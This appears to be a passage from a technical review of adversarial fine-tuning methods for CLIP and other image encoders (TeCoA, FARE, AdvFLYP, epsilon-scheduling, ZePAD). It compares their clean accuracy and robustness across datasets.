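At a budget of 2/255, TeCoA lost 13.1 points on average and FARE lost 6.1. Both used the same photographs and training settings, so just over half of TeCoA's loss came from its choice of target. The losses were also very uneven across datasets, with EuroSAT, on which ΔCLIP also did badly, accounting for nearly half of FARE's average loss.

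FARE has a built-in control. When ε is zero, the original encoder already has a training loss of zero, so fine-tuning leaves CLIP essentially unchanged. FARE's average drop of 6.1 points is therefore due to the perturbations.

By the same reasoning, the perturbations also produced FARE's gain on Caltech-101, which was 1.5 points at 2/255 and 1.4 at 4/255. This is the best evidence here that adversarial perturbations are needed for some gains in clean accuracy, and Salman and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50 also gained on Caltech-101 at a moderate perturbation budget. But Caltech-101 is the only one of the 13 datasets with a clear gain, and ordinary fine-tuning with a different loss might have produced as large a gain.

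TeCoA gained 5.3 points on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, but this result is less informative because TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels would probably have gained more. With a budget of 4/255, TeCoA's gain fell to 0.3 points.

Smaller budgets reduced accuracy less, but even 1/255 lowered it. On ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP that averaged 64.1% on the same 13 datasets, FARE reduced the average to 60.5% at 1/255 and to 48.6% at 4/255. TeCoA reduced it to 53.1% at 1/255. The original TeCoA recipe, with ten passes through ImageNet but two PGD steps, gave 50.3%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the shorter recipe with more PGD steps for its TeCoA baseline, so comparisons from different years may not use the same version of TeCoA.

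Accuracy also falls when an adversarially fine-tuned encoder replaces the original CLIP encoder inside a larger system. LLaVA answers questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a language model. On questions about text in photographs, it scored 37.1% with the original encoder, 31.9% with FARE and 24.1% with TeCoA, both at 2/255. Retraining the rest of LLaVA might have recovered some of the loss, but Schlarmann and colleagues didn't do this.

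### Why fine-tuning loses what pretraining sometimes gained

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Salman and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50 by 15 points. At the same budget, FARE lowered CLIP's CIFAR-10 accuracy by 17.5 points. The results probably differ mainly because each method was compared with a different ordinary network. Salman and colleagues pretrained both their ordinary and adversarial ResNets only on ImageNet, and the ordinary one scored just 78% on CIFAR-10.

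CLIP had made 32 passes through 400 million captioned images, about 5,000 times as many images as it processed during fine-tuning. It already scored 95.2% on CIFAR-10, so a regulariser had little room to improve its accuracy and much more room to reduce it. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' view that adversarial training helps most when a model overfits.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, also blame the departure from pretraining. They argue that changing CLIP's weights harms its generalisation even if the new training images are clean, and that training with class labels makes this worse. CLIP learned to match each image with its own caption, whereas TeCoA matches every photograph of a dog with the same short phrase.

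Their method, AdvFLYP, therefore continues CLIP's original kind of training on a million image-caption pairs from the web:

1. Take a batch of images with their captions.
2. Perturb all the images together, within the budget, to make the captions as hard as possible to match.
3. Update the image encoder so that each perturbed image matches its own caption better than the others in the batch.

A fuller version adds two penalties. The first limits how far a perturbed image's vector moves from the current encoder's vector for the clean image, and from the original CLIP's vector for the same perturbed image. The second does the same for the matching probabilities. Xing and colleagues found that the first helped clean accuracy and the second mainly helped robustness. They report better results than earlier methods across 14 datasets, and further improvement with more web data. They aimed to make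 CLIP robust with less damage to its existing abilities, not to make it more accurate.

An experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues supports the idea that drifting from pretraining does harm. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255 using two learning rates. The larger rate gave slightly better ImageNet accuracy (51.7% compared with 51.1%) but lowered the average on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. The larger updates evidently improved the fit to the fine-tuning data at the expense of the other datasets.

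Drift also depends on the budget, though. FARE penalises drift, but it still lost another six points on ViT-L/14 when the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255. A larger budget requires the encoder to give the same vector to a wider range of images, and some of the differences it then ignores may matter for a new task.

These tests may also overstate how much useful information the encoder has lost. The text vectors stay fixed, so moving the image vectors can spoil the match between them. If fine-tuning only rotated the image vectors, CLIP's accuracy could collapse, even though a new final layer could undo the rotation. Salman and colleagues fitted such a layer, so their results are hard to compare directly with these. Fitting one to the original CLIP and to the FARE encoders would show how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered.

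### Newer ways to guide the encoder

Several later methods keep TeCoA's basic design and add guidance from the original model or from richer text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, warn that applying adversarial training directly to CLIP may cause overfitting. Their method penalises predictions that differ from the original CLIP's. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* replaces class names with detailed descriptions of the training images. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to generate the perturbations.

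All three aim for a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also makes CLIP's text encoder robust, and reports that its robust models lose some clean performance on images.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports staying close to the original encoder. It compares eight methods, including its own, after fine-tuning on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. FARE, which keeps the encoder close to the original, beat TeCoA on ten of the eleven clean scores and AdvFLYP on nine. The paper's own method came first or joint first on nine.

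AdvFLYP may have performed less well here because all the methods shared the same training data. Part of its advantage over earlier methods came from using web captions instead of ImageNet labels, and here the other methods used web images too. A ranking of adversarial methods doesn't show whether any of them improves on ordinary fine-tuning with the same data.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, also aim for robustness, but they freeze the encoder and put an adversarially trained network in front of it to clean up each image.

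### Raising the budget gradually

Adversarial fine-tuning can also be done on the target task itself, by training the whole network on perturbed images. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* tested this on five datasets of ordinary-sized photographs, using six networks pretrained without adversarial training, two of them CLIP encoders. The aim was to make the networks robust on the target task without losing as much clean accuracy.

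Adversarial fine-tuning usually applies the full perturbation budget from the first epoch. In a preliminary test with two transformers, even an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and on some tasks the network learned almost nothing.

A fixed budget also delayed learning. Ordinary fine-tuning improved validation accuracy from the first epoch, but at 4/255 accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, until epoch 25 on Cars and until past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays correlated with lower final accuracy (the correlation was above 0.9 in magnitude). Because the learning rate fell during training, a network that started learning late probably had only small updates left.

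The proposed remedy, epsilon-scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and introduces the perturbations gradually. At epoch t, the budget is this fraction of its final value:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

With a final budget of 4/255, for example, the network trains at 1.6/255 in epoch 22. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six networks.

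| Target task | Fixed, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 | 69.2 | 2.6 | 64.8 |
| Cars | 25.7 | 82.4 | 4.7 | 77.3 |
| Dog breeds | 46.0 | 70.8 | 20.0 | 59.0 |
| Bird species | 47.2 | 77.4 | 19.5 | 70.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4 | 81.0 | 50.4 | 75.5 |

Averaged over the five tasks, the schedule raised clean accuracy at 4/255 from 38% to 76% and accuracy under attack from 21% to 36%. The attack results were less consistent than the clean ones, since the fixed budget produced the more robust network in 9 of the 30 combinations of network and task.

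The two CLIP encoders did worst with a fixed perturbation budget. At 4/255 they averaged only 13% and 24% clean accuracy, while each of the four networks pretrained on labelled images averaged at least 37%. With the schedule, the CLIP encoders reached 74% and 81%. Their features were evidently useful for these tasks, but strong perturbations at the start of fine-tuning prevented the networks from using them.

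The study also trained a Swin transformer on Cars for 12 ordinary epochs and then switched straight to the full budget of 4/255. The network had already learned the task, but its clean accuracy fell to 1.9% and did not recover, so delay can't be the only problem. Starting the perturbations at zero and raising them steadily from the first epoch to the last gave 82.3%, close to the 84.7% from the standard schedule. The gradual increase therefore matters more than the initial period of ordinary training.

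Reaching the full budget earlier also trades some clean accuracy for accuracy under attack. With the 12 ordinary epochs kept, reaching it at epoch 37 gave 84.7% clean accuracy and 43.2% under attack, while reaching it at epoch 30 gave 83.0% and 47.3%. Delaying it to epoch 50 lowered accuracy under attack to 35.8% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.8%.

Scheduling the budget nearly removed the advantage in clean accuracy from starting with a robust network. On Aircraft at 4/255, an ordinary Swin with the schedule reached 73.8% clean accuracy, while an adversarially pretrained Swin with a fixed budget reached 74.0%. But the adversarially pretrained Swin was far more robust, with 56.5% accuracy under attack compared with 32.0% for the ordinary Swin.

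These gains are all relative to fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget, which is a very weak baseline for clean accuracy. The study doesn't claim that scheduled perturbations improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The schedule mostly preserves what the network learns before the perturbations become strong.

### Keeping clean accuracy with extra encoders

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents ZePAD, a method intended to make a public encoder harder to attack while keeping or even improving clean accuracy. ZePAD combines two public self-supervised encoders, which it fine-tunes adversarially, with a third encoder trained only on the user's own clean images.

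Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD gives more weight to the more confident ones. If a classifier's highest class probability is m, its confidence score is

$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

ZePAD divides each score by the sum of all three to get the weights. If the highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are about 70%, 19% and 12%. Lei and colleagues expect the clean encoder to be the most confident on ordinary images and the other two to get most of the weight on attacked ones.

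They tested ZePAD with public encoders from eleven self-supervised methods. On all six target tasks, encoders pretrained on ImageNet were less accurate without ZePAD than those pretrained on CIFAR-10, and they gained more clean accuracy from it. With ImageNet pretraining, average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 98.0% on photographs of animals and from 65.2% to 94.4% on SVHN's house numbers. When pretraining and the target task both used CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.6%, and four of the eleven encoders became less accurate. With ZePAD, the average accuracy on each task differed by at most two percentage points between the two kinds of pretraining.

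This suggests that most of the clean gain comes from the third encoder, which learned from the target images in both cases. Utrera and colleagues had already found that a network trained from scratch on all of SVHN could beat every transferred one.

An ablation supports this. It used one public encoder, pretrained on CIFAR-10, and tested it on photographs of ten kinds of animal. The attacker did not know the target task and had a perturbation budget of 10/255.

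| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoder alone | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| ZePAD without adversarial fine-tuning | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| ZePAD without the clean encoder | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Combining the encoders without adversarial fine-tuning gave 5.8 of the 6.7 points gained on clean inputs. Removing the clean encoder eliminated the whole gain, even though two adversarially fine-tuned encoders remained. Adversarial fine-tuning helped much more under attack, adding 15 points.

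Adversarial fine-tuning also added 0.8 points of clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that the perturbations helped. The difference is small and comes from one encoder on one task, and the ablation removes the adversarial fine-tuning instead of replacing it with ordinary fine-tuning. A fair control would fine-tune the same two public encoders on clean images for the same 20 epochs and keep the rest of ZePAD unchanged.
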